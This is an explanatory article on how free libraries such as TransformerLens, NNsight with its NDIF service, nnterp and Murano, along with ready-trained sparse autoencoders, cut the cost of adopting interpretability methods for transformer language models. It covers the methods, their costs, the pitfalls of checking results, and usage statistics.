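# How open-source tools and low costs spread interpretability methods

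## What interpretability methods are and what it costs to use them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Engineers choose a network's design, data and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numerical weights that determine what the network does, and nobody writes down what those weights mean. Comparing a network's inputs with its outputs shows how it behaves on the cases tried, while interpretability researchers study the computation in between. The most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to describe that computation in terms that might be as explicit as pseudocode, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls reverse engineering. Many people in the field hope this knowledge will help them detect and control dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

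An interpretability method is a way to find out how a trained network represents information or produces its output. Since about 2022, researchers have published free software libraries, ready-trained components and shared copies of models that make many of these methods far cheaper to adopt. The savings depend on what each method involves and what it would cost without these resources.

### Layers, residual stream and activations

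Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, the smallest of four models OpenAI released under that name in 2019, the list has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, of which GPT-2 small has twelve. Each layer has two main parts: an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

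Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so a running total travels up through the network, and researchers call this total the residual stream. The idea owes much to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. With the normalisation steps left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

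$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once that layer's attention module has added its share. Applying the formula layer by layer shows that the final vector equals the initial one plus everything that any component added along the way. This is a great convenience for research, because it lets someone split a prediction into contributions and ask which component supplied what.

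A network's activations at an internal point are the numbers it computes there while processing an input. They change with the input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed. Nearly all the methods below involve recording activations, or overwriting some of them partway through a run to see whether the output changes.

### Four methods

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a labelled property. To find out whether a model registers the tense of a sentence, a researcher labels some sentences as past or present, runs them through the model, records the residual stream at one layer and trains the classifier on those vectors. If the classifier does well on new sentences, tense can be read from that layer, and the classifier's weights give a direction in the activations that correlates with tense. Labelling the examples takes work. A more serious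 problem, which Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, is that probes pick up correlations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher replaces the activation with one from another input and sees whether the output changes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the two prompts are "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". Copying activations from the Italian run into the French one, one component at a time, shows which of them push the answer from Paris towards Rome. The test only covers what differs between the prompts, so it cannot find whatever makes the model answer with a city at all, since that is the same in both runs. Each replacement also needs its own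 run of the model, so testing many components of a large model takes a lot of compute.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem, which is what to count as a unit. Many single neurons are poor units because they respond to unrelated things; Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that fires for both cats and cars. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps a little with the others. An SAE is a small additional network meant to recover these directions. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and each learned direction, with its strength on a given input, is called a latent. (A similar network, the transcoder, imitates what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its own input.) Training an SAE requires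 no labels, but someone must then work out what each latent stands for, commonly by reading the texts on which it is strongest. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this often yields a plausible explanation even for a direction picked arbitrarily.

Researchers use circuit analysis to explain a whole behaviour. A circuit is a set of network components claimed to carry out that behaviour, along with the connections that pass information between them. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a first name and surname appeared earlier and the first name comes up again, the pair makes the surname more likely to come next. Attention heads work in parallel, several to each attention module. To establish a circuit, researchers usually patch components, then the connections between them, and test whether the proposed set accounts for the behaviour. Barez and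 colleagues point out that most current discovery methods explain how a model produced one specific token, and that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway while missing others that do the same job.

### The five parts of adoption cost

Adoption cost is everything a researcher must spend before getting a first result from a method. It consists of access to a model, code to reach its internals, computing power to train any auxiliary object, learning the method, and checking the result. A small study shows how these parts differ.

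Suppose a researcher with no interpretability library wants to know where GPT-2 small stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, provide the template. They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, a sibling with 1.5 billion parameters, so the small model here is an illustration. Their procedure, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. In the clean run the model reads the prompt and the researcher saves every activation. In the corrupted run, random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle" hides the subject and the model tends to lose the answer. The last run repeats the corrupted one but puts back a single saved activation, at one layer and one token. Its effect is

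$$\mathrm{IE} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{corrupted, one state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{corrupted})$$

and a large value marks a place that matters for recalling the fact. Over 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, won back 8.7 percentage points on average.

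Our researcher only has to download the model, because OpenAI published the weights. If the model were sold only through a commercial interface, the study would probably end here, since such interfaces seldom expose activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), a paper on remote access to large open models, cites earlier work calling for interfaces more transparent than the commercial ones. Even when the weights are open, somebody still needs the hardware to run the largest models.

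Writing the code takes much of the time. Software for running a language model is built to return predictions, but causal tracing has to save a vector at every layer and then put one of them back during a later run. To do this, the researcher writes hooks, pieces of code attached to a point in the network that read or change the activations there. The researcher has to read someone else's model code to find which variable is the residual stream and whether a given line comes before or after the attention update. Mistakes are hard to notice because a hook on the wrong layer still produces a neat chart. They are also easy to make, and Meng and colleagues warn readers that their layer-by-layer results number the layers from 0, not 1. Moving to another model can mean redoing part of the work, because models differ in structure. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, runs attention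 and MLP in parallel, while GPT-2 runs them in sequence.

Patching takes little computing in this case because it trains nothing. A ten-token prompt and twelve layers give 120 places to restore. Meng and colleagues repeated each fact with ten samples of noise, which would make 1,200 restored runs per fact and 1.2 million for a thousand facts. One graphics card can handle them because the runs are short and the model is tiny by current standards. A probe would also require training a small classifier. A sparse autoencoder would need much more computing, since it typically has more parameters than the layer it is meant to explain.

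The effort of learning the method is harder to put in numbers. The researcher Neel Nanda says he wrote *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* because the field has a lot of jargon, scattered across papers that weren't designed as introductions. A newcomer also has to find out that activation patching, causal tracing, causal mediation analysis and interchange intervention belong to one family of methods. Newcomers need practical knowledge too, such as how much noise to add. Meng and colleagues set the noise at three times the normal spread of the token vectors because they found that noise at one times the spread barely hurts the prediction and leaves almost nothing to restore. Someone who doesn't know this could easily conclude that the fact has no location in the model.

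Checking the result is the easiest step to skip. Meng and colleagues varied the noise, corrupted additional tokens and repeated the traces on several other models. They also looked at individual cases that break the average pattern. For a question about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name. In their most striking test, they edited the weights of an MLP in the middle layers to change the model's answer. This worked very well, which looks like good evidence that the fact was stored there.

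Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit in the traced layer is weaker evidence of where a fact is stored than it looks. Using 652 facts that GPT-J already knew, they compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit at that layer succeeded. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for this editing method, and close to zero at most other layers. The average edit score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so an edit that succeeded in the traced layer would probably have succeeded elsewhere too. Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as a reasonable way to study how information flows through a model. But a state can matter for recall without being the place to change the fact, and our researcher could easily have assumed otherwise after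 a week of clean-looking results.

Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that they often skip validation because it takes so much time and mental effort. Open-source tools can't remove all of this work, because someone has to think of a rival explanation before any software can test it.

### How TransformerLens began

Companies with their own interpretability teams could pay for the code once and share it internally. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, did this with a tool that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described in *Garcon*. Nanda worked on Anthropic's interpretability team with Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, and then left. By February 2023, when the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2023) published an interview with him, he was working independently and producing resources to help build the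 field.

The best-known of those resources is TransformerLens, a free library for looking inside language models. It was first called EasyTransformer, according to the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, and was soon renamed. In the project's README, the introductory page that comes with the code, Nanda writes that after leaving Anthropic and trying independent research, he "got extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He says there was excellent free software for using and training models but very little for taking them apart. This is his own recollection of his motives, but it fits with the README, which credits Garcon's interface as a heavy inspiration for the library's core features. In effect, Nanda built a public version of the kind of tool he had lost access to when he left Anthropic.

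Nanda says in an early version of the TransformerLens documentation that he wanted the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result to be as small as possible. The library was meant to reduce the effort of writing code, and tutorials written around it later reduced the effort of learning as well. The library's effect on how well researchers check their results is less obvious. It makes a control run as easy as the first patching run, so researchers could spend the time saved on testing their results properly or on producing more first results.

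### Convenient and informative methods

An interpretability method is convenient if it takes little money or effort to use. It is informative if its result gives us reason to change our beliefs about the model, even once we know the result of a baseline (a simpler method run on the same task).

Convenience in this sense depends on what other people have released. A sparse autoencoder is expensive to train but convenient to use if someone else has released one. Informativeness depends on the question and on the baseline. In Hase and colleagues' data, the choice of layer alone accounts for 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the causal tracing result raises this to 94.8%. Causal tracing is therefore close to uninformative for choosing where to edit, though it may be quite informative about which states a model relies on when it recalls a fact.

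A convenient method can also be informative. But if researchers choose methods mainly by how much time and money they take, and releases reduce these much more for some methods than for others, researchers will concentrate on whichever methods have been packaged, whether or not they beat simpler alternatives. Download counts alone can't show that this has happened, since a method may be popular because it works. Researchers also have to compare the popular method with baselines on the same tasks.

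The other question is whether the tools outlast the research questions they were built for. Answering it requires different evidence, namely who maintains a tool and what people use it for once the original question has been answered or dropped. The answers to the two questions could differ. A library might stay in daily use for a decade even though people often use it to apply weak methods, or a short-lived release might settle something important. How long a tool stays useful probably also depends on the kind of release. Code that exposes activations can be used to study almost any question about them, while an autoencoder trained on one layer of one model is of little use once people lose interest in that model.

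## Libraries that give access to a model's internals

Most researchers get open language models from HuggingFace, a company that hosts the weights and publishes *transformers*, a free library of code for running them. That code runs on PyTorch, the general-purpose software used to build most neural networks. PyTorch already supports hooks, so a researcher could do nearly everything in this section by hand. The libraries described here make this easier by finding the right place in someone else's code, attaching hooks there and cleaning up afterwards. One also comes with a service that lets researchers work without owning the hardware.

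Libraries that give access to a model's internals follow two main designs. TransformerLens originally rewrote every model into one standard form, while NNsight leaves the model as HuggingFace wrote it and attaches the researcher's edits from outside.

### TransformerLens: one implementation for every model

Before version 3, TransformerLens users loaded a model by passing its name, such as "gpt2", to a component called HookedTransformer. The component downloaded the published weights, rearranged them into the library's layout and ran the model with the library's own transformer code, which was the same for every supported model.

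That code has hook points at fixed places, with the same names in every model. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` refers to the residual stream as it enters the first layer, and `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` refers to the first layer's attention pattern, the weights that set how much each token draws on the others. The function `run_with_cache` runs a prompt and returns the predictions together with the activations at the hook points, while `run_with_hooks` runs the model with the user's own edits attached. The causal tracing study of the Space Needle would use `run_with_cache` for the clean run and `run_with_hooks` to put a saved state back. Repeating the study on another supported model would mostly mean changing the model's name in the code.

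HookedTransformer also altered the weights as it loaded them, to make the model easier to take apart. A transformer normalises the residual stream before each module reads it, then multiplies the result by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. If the module's next step is a matrix $W$ with bias $b$, then

$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = (W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma))\,\hat{x} + (W\beta + b)$$

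where $\hat{x}$ is the normalised vector. The right-hand side has no separate scale or shift, because the library has folded both into a new matrix and a new bias. By default it also subtracted the mean from whatever each component writes to the residual stream, which has no effect on a model whose normalisation removes the mean anyway. The model's predictions stay the same apart from rounding. Some of the internal numbers change, though, so activations from HookedTransformer don't always match activations from the same model in HuggingFace's code.

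The conversion takes time on every load. In the paper *NNsight and NDIF*, the NNsight developers timed four libraries on the same machine. TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, while the other three took between 4.5 and 6.0. The developers attribute the difference to the conversion of the weights, which is probably correct. Once the model had loaded, activation patching took about a third of a second in all four libraries. An extra fifteen seconds hardly matters to most projects. The larger burden fell on the maintainers, who had to write a new implementation for each new architecture before anyone could study it this way.

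### NNsight: the original model with edits attached

NNsight comes from a group based mainly at Northeastern University in Boston. In their own example, they load Llama 3.1 8B, give it the prompt "The truth is the", and set three neurons in one MLP to 10 at the last token. The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth".

The intervention takes six lines in plain PyTorch. The code here follows the original with some names changed, and `mlp` is the matrix that maps that MLP's neuron activations to the residual stream.

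```python
def set_neurons(module, args):
    args[0][:, -1, neurons] = 10
handle = mlp.register_forward_pre_hook(set_neurons)
batch = tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt")
result = model(**batch)
handle.remove()
```

The first two lines define a function that overwrites the three values. The third attaches it, so that PyTorch calls it just before applying the matrix. The fourth splits the prompt into tokens, the fifth runs the model, and the last detaches the function. If the researcher forgets the last line, the edit affects every later run in the session, usually without an error message.

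With NNsight it takes three lines:

```python
with model.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
```

The first line replaces four of the old ones, because NNsight tokenises the prompt, attaches the hook, runs the model and detaches the hook when the block ends. The second line makes the edit almost as before, but no longer needs a function around it. The third saves the output, since NNsight discards any internal value that the user hasn't asked to save. Setting `remote=True` sends the whole job to a shared server, and leaving it out runs the job locally.

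For one edit, the NNsight version is only three lines shorter than the plain PyTorch version. The difference grows with the number of places a study accesses, because plain PyTorch needs a separate hook for each place, while a single NNsight block can reach them all. With either version, the researcher must already know which three neurons to change and that they are the input of this matrix, not its output.

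### What the intervention graph does

The code inside an NNsight block doesn't run straight away. In the design that the paper describes, `mlp.input` is at first a placeholder for a value that the model hasn't computed yet. Each operation on a placeholder adds a step to a record called the intervention graph. When the block ends, NNsight joins this graph to the model's own computation and runs the two together.

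To define the joining exactly, they write the model as a computation graph $C = (V, A, E)$, in which $V$ is the set of values, $A$ the set of operations, and $E$ the connections between them. The user's edit is a smaller graph $C' = (V', A', E')$ of the same kind. Two sets of connections link them:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The connections in $\mathcal{G}$, called getters, carry values from the model into the user's operations, and those in $\mathcal{S}$, called setters, carry the results back. In the three-neuron case, a getter carries the MLP's neuron values to the user's operation, which overwrites three of them, and a setter passes the altered vector to the matrix.

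The combined graph must not contain a loop. In one run, a researcher can copy the residual stream from layer 5 to layer 10 but not from layer 10 to layer 5, because the value at layer 10 depends on the value at layer 5. Copying backwards takes two runs, which NNsight can group in a session so that the later run can use values from the earlier one.

Since the graph is only a list of operations, the researcher can save it as a file, share it or send it to another machine. NNsight can also run the graph on stand-in tensors, which have shapes but no contents, to catch mismatched shapes before running the real model.

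nnsight's implementation has changed since the paper, though its interface looks much the same. According to the package page for nnsight 0.8.4, the user's code now runs interleaved with the model, and reading `.output` gives the real tensor once the model reaches that module. The page's first example loads GPT-2 with the class `TransformersModel`, while the paper used `LanguageModel`, so code copied from the paper may need updating.

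### NDIF and the cost of hardware

NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is the service behind `remote=True`. The US National Science Foundation partly funds the service, which keeps a selection of open models loaded on a computing cluster. The researcher's computer holds only an outline of the model, with the shapes of its parts but none of the weights. It sends the intervention graph to NDIF, which passes it to the machines that hold the model. NDIF splits the weights of a very large model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, across many graphics cards, and each card receives the whole graph and runs it on its own slice. The researcher gets back only the values marked for saving.

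Strangers can safely share one loaded model only if they can't interfere with each other. Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, let its users run arbitrary code inside the model, so each user needed a separate copy, which is expensive. NDIF accepts graphs, runs them without permanently changing the model, and gives users copies of the weights to work on.

To measure how much this slows an experiment, the developers ran activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts with models from OPT, a family Meta released in many sizes, first on a machine with four H100 graphics cards and then through NDIF. Times are in seconds.

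| OPT model | Loading, own machine | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 30 billion | 11.34 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 1.30 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |

NDIF saves nearly all the loading time because the model is already in memory. Patching itself took about 0.3 to 0.9 seconds longer through NDIF at every model size. The developers conclude that remote execution saves time from about 3 billion parameters upwards, which can only be right if loading time is included. At 66 billion parameters, someone who loads the model once and keeps it loaded would match NDIF's total time after about 27 batches.

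But this comparison is with a researcher who has four H100s to hand. For someone with a laptop, the alternative to 2.74 seconds is not running the experiment at all, and NDIF's main benefit is probably there. (The same paper includes a survey of published work which found that most researchers still study small models.)

The developers also compared NDIF with Petals, an older service that spreads a model over computers that its users contribute. The two were about equally fast at ordinary prediction. NDIF was much faster at patching, because Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back, while NDIF edits them in place.

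People who share a machine may have to wait their turn. In a load test with up to 100 simulated users and Llama 3.1 8B on one graphics card, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. Each simulated user asked for one layer's output on a prompt of at most about 24 tokens. A real study can involve thousands of patching runs, so the test gives little idea of the wait on a busy day. NDIF also doesn't work with closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, because it needs the weights. Its developers argue that companies could offer the same kind of access without revealing the weights, and they encourage companies to do so.

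### Consistent names or exact behaviour

In *nnterp*, Dumas (2025) describes the choice between the two designs as one between a consistent interface and the model's exact behaviour.

A reimplementation can differ from the original because of mistakes or rounding. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives a measured example of rounding errors in Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network, which makes the results diverge further. With Mixtral in half precision, *Special Cases* reports that the errors in the logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities) had a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is too small to matter for most studies, but it is an average over many tokens, and errors could be larger in an experiment on the few tokens that took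 a different route.

NNsight runs HuggingFace's code for each model unchanged, but it also keeps HuggingFace's names for the model's parts, which vary between models. The list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, so a researcher comparing the two has to look up both names and keep two versions of the code. A more serious problem is that HuggingFace's code can change.

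Dumas gives an example from *transformers*. Up to version 4.53, a layer of a Llama or Qwen model returned a tuple, a short list with the activations as its first item, so researchers wrote `output[0]` to get them. From version 4.54, the layer returned the activations directly, as one block of numbers whose first dimension indexes the prompts in the batch. `output[0]` still runs, but it now returns only the first prompt's activations.

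A probe-training example in *NNsight and NDIF* shows how this could go unnoticed. It reads a Llama layer as `output[0]` and processes two texts at a time. After the change, a script with that line would train on the first text of each pair and drop the second. The script wouldn't crash, and the probe would probably still learn something, so the researcher would get a slightly worse probe and have no reason to suspect the software. Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but he doesn't list them or say how many published results it affected.

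HookedTransformer users would mostly have been unaffected, since their models ran on TransformerLens's own code. This advantage of reimplementing models is easy to overlook in discussions of rounding errors.

### How nnterp checks a model

Dumas wrote nnterp, a thin layer on top of NNsight, to provide consistent names without rewriting any models. It uses renaming rules for each architecture, so `model.layers_output[5]` gives the output of the same layer in GPT-2, Llama or Gemma. This accessor returns the activations themselves whether the layer outputs a tuple or a plain tensor, so code that uses it avoids the 4.54 problem. The paper's appendix lists 26 model classes that passed Dumas's tests, though four lack full support for attention patterns.

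Each time a user loads a model, nnterp runs four tests:

- that the outputs of the model's parts have the expected shapes
- that the attention weights for each token sum to 1, where the user has switched on access to them
- that an intervention changes the model's output
- that skipping layers leaves the order of cause and effect intact

Dumas says the tests caught the 4.54 change on the day it came out. The shape test is the most likely to have caught it, since the change removed a level of nesting. The tests run on the user's computer against whatever version of *transformers* is installed there, so they can catch a change that nnterp's maintainer hasn't heard of yet.

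He calls them sanity checks and warns that they may miss subtle bugs. For example, if a renaming rule pointed to the residual stream before the attention update when the user wanted it afterwards, the shapes would be right, the attention weights would still sum to 1, and interventions would still change the output. Access to attention patterns is even more fragile, because nnterp finds them through a variable name in HuggingFace's source code, which a programmer there could change at any time.

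### TransformerBridge and its 9,000 models

TransformerLens has since switched to wrapping existing models too. In April 2026, its maintainer announced TransformerBridge as the replacement for HookedTransformer in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026). He calls having to reimplement each new model the biggest problem with the earlier versions. Support for new models came late, and every difference from HuggingFace's version was a possible bug.

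TransformerBridge keeps HuggingFace's model and puts an adapter around it. The adapter maps the parts of one architecture onto a standard set (embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation and so on) and attaches hook points with standard names. Writing an adapter is much less work than writing a transformer. Version 2.0 of the library supported about two dozen model families, and version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures. Larson is also working on a tool that would have Claude draft the adapter for a new architecture.

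Old code mostly still runs, because the library translates the old hook names into the new ones. The largest change in behaviour is that TransformerBridge leaves the weights unchanged by default. According to the migration guide, TransformerLens users whose analysis relies on folded and centred weights must call `enable_compatibility_mode`. Someone who changes only the loading line will get a working script with somewhat different activations. The effect resembles that of the 4.54 change, but the maintainers documented this one prominently. At its release, the new version also lacked the old option for spreading a model over several graphics cards, which matters to people who study large models.

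According to its README, TransformerLens supports more than 9,000 models in over 50 architecture families. That is somewhat under 200 models per family, so most must be different sizes or retrained versions of models that share an adapter. A model counts as supported if an adapter exists for its architecture, even if nobody has tested that particular model. The official list, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models*, has separate columns for a model's status, the quality of its English text and the date of verification, and the maintainers write there that testing of further models continues. The function that looks up a model, in the *transformer_lens.model_bridge.sources.transformers* module, also returns "is_supported" and "verified" as separate values. Larson's announcement doesn't give the number of verified models.

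According to a copy of the project's change log on GitCode, a contributor added an adapter for a new Qwen architecture and tested it on a tiny model built for such tests, whose logits matched HuggingFace's exactly. The contributor registered the 35-billion-parameter models, the ones people would want to study, without verifying them, because testing them needs bigger hardware. The adapter will probably work for them too. The main verification suite also doesn't cover Mamba models, which process text without standard attention, because it assumes a transformer. The maintainers have written 81 separate tests for them.

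Contributors verify an adapter when they submit it by comparing its output with that of the underlying HuggingFace model. A later release of *transformers* could still break an adapter that passed. TransformerLens now has this weakness, which Dumas found in wrapping, because it gave up its own implementations. A cautious user would check the verification date and repeat a few comparisons on their installed version of *transformers*.

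### Libraries that save later steps

Several newer libraries use NNsight or plain PyTorch hooks to access activations, the first step of a study, and reduce the work researchers do in later steps.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published pyvene in 2024. It lets researchers specify an intervention in a configuration instead of writing code for it, and the library attaches the hooks that collect or overwrite activations. This saves coding mainly in studies that repeat one kind of intervention at many places in a model. pyvene can run on top of NNsight, and in timings by NNsight's developers it was about as fast as the other libraries.

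Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, aim at people who want to explain a particular model and would prefer not to assemble a toolchain first. Their library covers two families of methods. Attribution methods score how much each word of the input contributed to a prediction, and Interpreto has ten of them. The other family looks for concepts in the activations, in four steps:

1. Interpreto splits the model at a chosen layer, using NNsight, and collects activations from a set of texts.
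2. It learns a set of recurring patterns from them, with a sparse autoencoder or one of several older techniques.
3. It labels each pattern, for example with the texts that activate it most strongly or with a description from a language model.
4. It estimates how much each pattern matters to the model's predictions.

In a comparison table by Poché and colleagues, TransformerLens, NNsight and nnterp cover only the first of these steps. Interpreto mainly saves researchers the work of learning separate tools and joining them together. Computing time stays about the same. Attributions take seconds, a small concept study takes minutes on a consumer graphics card, and a large sparse autoencoder can take hours. Interpreto also includes two measures of how faithful attributions are to the model, and seven that assess concepts for faithfulness, sparsity, stability or usefulness. This makes it one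 of the few libraries here that make explanations easier to check, at least for researchers who choose to run the measures.

A researcher who records activations with one library, finds important attention heads with a second and patches them with a third has to translate names and formats each time. *Murano* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this by turning each operation into a step with declared inputs and outputs. The researcher lists the steps in order, and before each one runs, Murano checks that its inputs exist and have the declared type. Each model component has the same address in every step. For instance, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query part of attention head 3 in layer 5, at the last token.

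There is little evidence so far that this saves effort. For one pass of an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, Bayat Makou and colleagues count 10 statements of core code with Murano and 14 with NNsight. They say that such counts don't measure usability, and they didn't test how long users take or how many mistakes users make.

Murano has also been used to reproduce earlier studies. The LLaMA experiment adds to the activations a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and measures how far this moves the model's judgement from FALSE to TRUE. Murano gave 0.88, close to the original study's 0.85. In a related comparison of probe accuracies, the largest gap between Murano's figure and the original was over 10 percentage points.

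Bayat Makou and colleagues also revisited a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that picks the right name to finish a sentence. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then John hands someone a drink, the model should answer Mary. Patching one attention head at a time confirmed that three heads from the original study have the strongest effect. They then replaced the output of all three heads with its average. If the model depended on these heads, its preference for the right name should have dropped, but the logit difference between the two names rose from 3.484 to 3.520. They conclude that this test doesn't show the heads to be necessary. The check takes little extra work once the first experiment is set up, and it changes what can be concluded about the three heads.

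These libraries build on one another. Murano runs on nnterp, which runs on NNsight, which runs on HuggingFace's *transformers*. Interpreto also depends on NNsight. Each layer saves its users some work, but an update to any layer can change a result.

### What usage figures can show

NNsight has clearly become more popular, though the available numbers come from outside trackers that may count differently. Ecosyste.ms' *nnsight* page listed 155 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-sharing site GitHub) in June 2024, and Ecosyste.ms had counted 388 by October 2024. SourcePulse's *nnsight by ndif-team* listed 820 in February 2026. The Ecosyste.ms page also listed 2,970 downloads in a month in June 2024, and DepScope's *nnsight* page listed 6,807 a week in March 2026. If the download counts are comparable, downloads rose roughly tenfold in under two years.

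Download counts don't show that ten times as many people use NNsight. Automated software tests download a library again on each run, and so does a tutorial notebook on a rented machine. Anyone who installs Interpreto or Murano also installs NNsight and may never call it directly. All-time totals can mislead even more. In June 2026, pepy.tech listed over a million total downloads for *transformers-interpret*, an older explanation library, but only 4,498 in the previous 30 days, including automated traffic. Stars are also an imperfect measure of use because people rarely remove them when they stop using something, and the Linux Foundation's dashboard LFX Insights carries a warning that they can be artificially inflated.

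A list of studies is better evidence of use than download counts. Download counts don't record what people used a library for, or whether they got a result, compared it with a baseline or gave up after the tutorial. The TransformerLens README has a gallery of eight pieces of research done with the library, including work on how small networks learn arithmetic and on automating the search for circuits. Nanda, who created the library, is an author of five of them. The gallery shows what these researchers used TransformerLens for, but it can't show how widely people use the library today, because the maintainers chose the examples and those with a date are from 2023.

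## Ready-trained sparse autoencoders

The libraries described so far give researchers a model's activations, which is enough to start patching or probing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to be trained first, but researchers can skip this step by downloading one that someone else has already paid to train. In the best-documented cases, Google paid for the training.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder reads an activation $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, and computes a strength for each of $M$ latents, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two halves as

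$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, the two $b$ terms are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

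The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is $\lambda$ times the number of latents with a non-zero strength. Without the second term, training would not push the autoencoder to use only a few latents per token, and a list of thousands of active latents would be no easier to read than the original activation.

Earlier SAEs mostly used ReLU for $\sigma$, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A ReLU encoder can only ignore weak matches by subtracting an offset from everything, which understates the strong matches too. Google's SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$:

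$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Anything above the threshold passes through unchanged. (A common alternative, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest strengths, so every token gets the same number of latents whether it needs them or not.)

In an invented example with three latents, the activation is $x = (2.0, 0.3)$, the encoder and decoder use the same directions, and all offsets are zero. The encoder multiplies each direction by the activation, entry by entry, and adds up the results. For the third latent, whose direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, that gives $0.6 \times 2.0 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 1.44$.

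| Latent | Direction | Before JumpReLU | Threshold | After JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.44 | 1.5 | 0 |

The decoder rebuilds the activation as $(2.0, 0)$. The squared error is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ and one active latent, the loss is 0.19. With the same weights and plain ReLU, all three latents would stay active, the rebuilt vector would be about $(2.86, 1.45)$, and the loss would be about 2.37.

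If the second latent's threshold fell below 0.3, the SAE would rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty for using two latents would raise the loss slightly to 0.20. With $\lambda = 0.05$ the order reverses, and the loss is 0.10 with two latents and 0.14 with one. In this example, adding the second latent lowers the loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than $\lambda$. Publishers can therefore make several SAEs of different sparsity from the same data by varying $\lambda$. This trade-off also means that an SAE can leave out a weak component that is present in the activation.

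### What Gemma Scope cost Google

Before 2024, most SAE research used very small models. Work on larger ones usually covered a single layer, and some of it used proprietary models that outsiders couldn't study. On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) announced a free suite of SAEs for Gemma 2, Google's family of open models.

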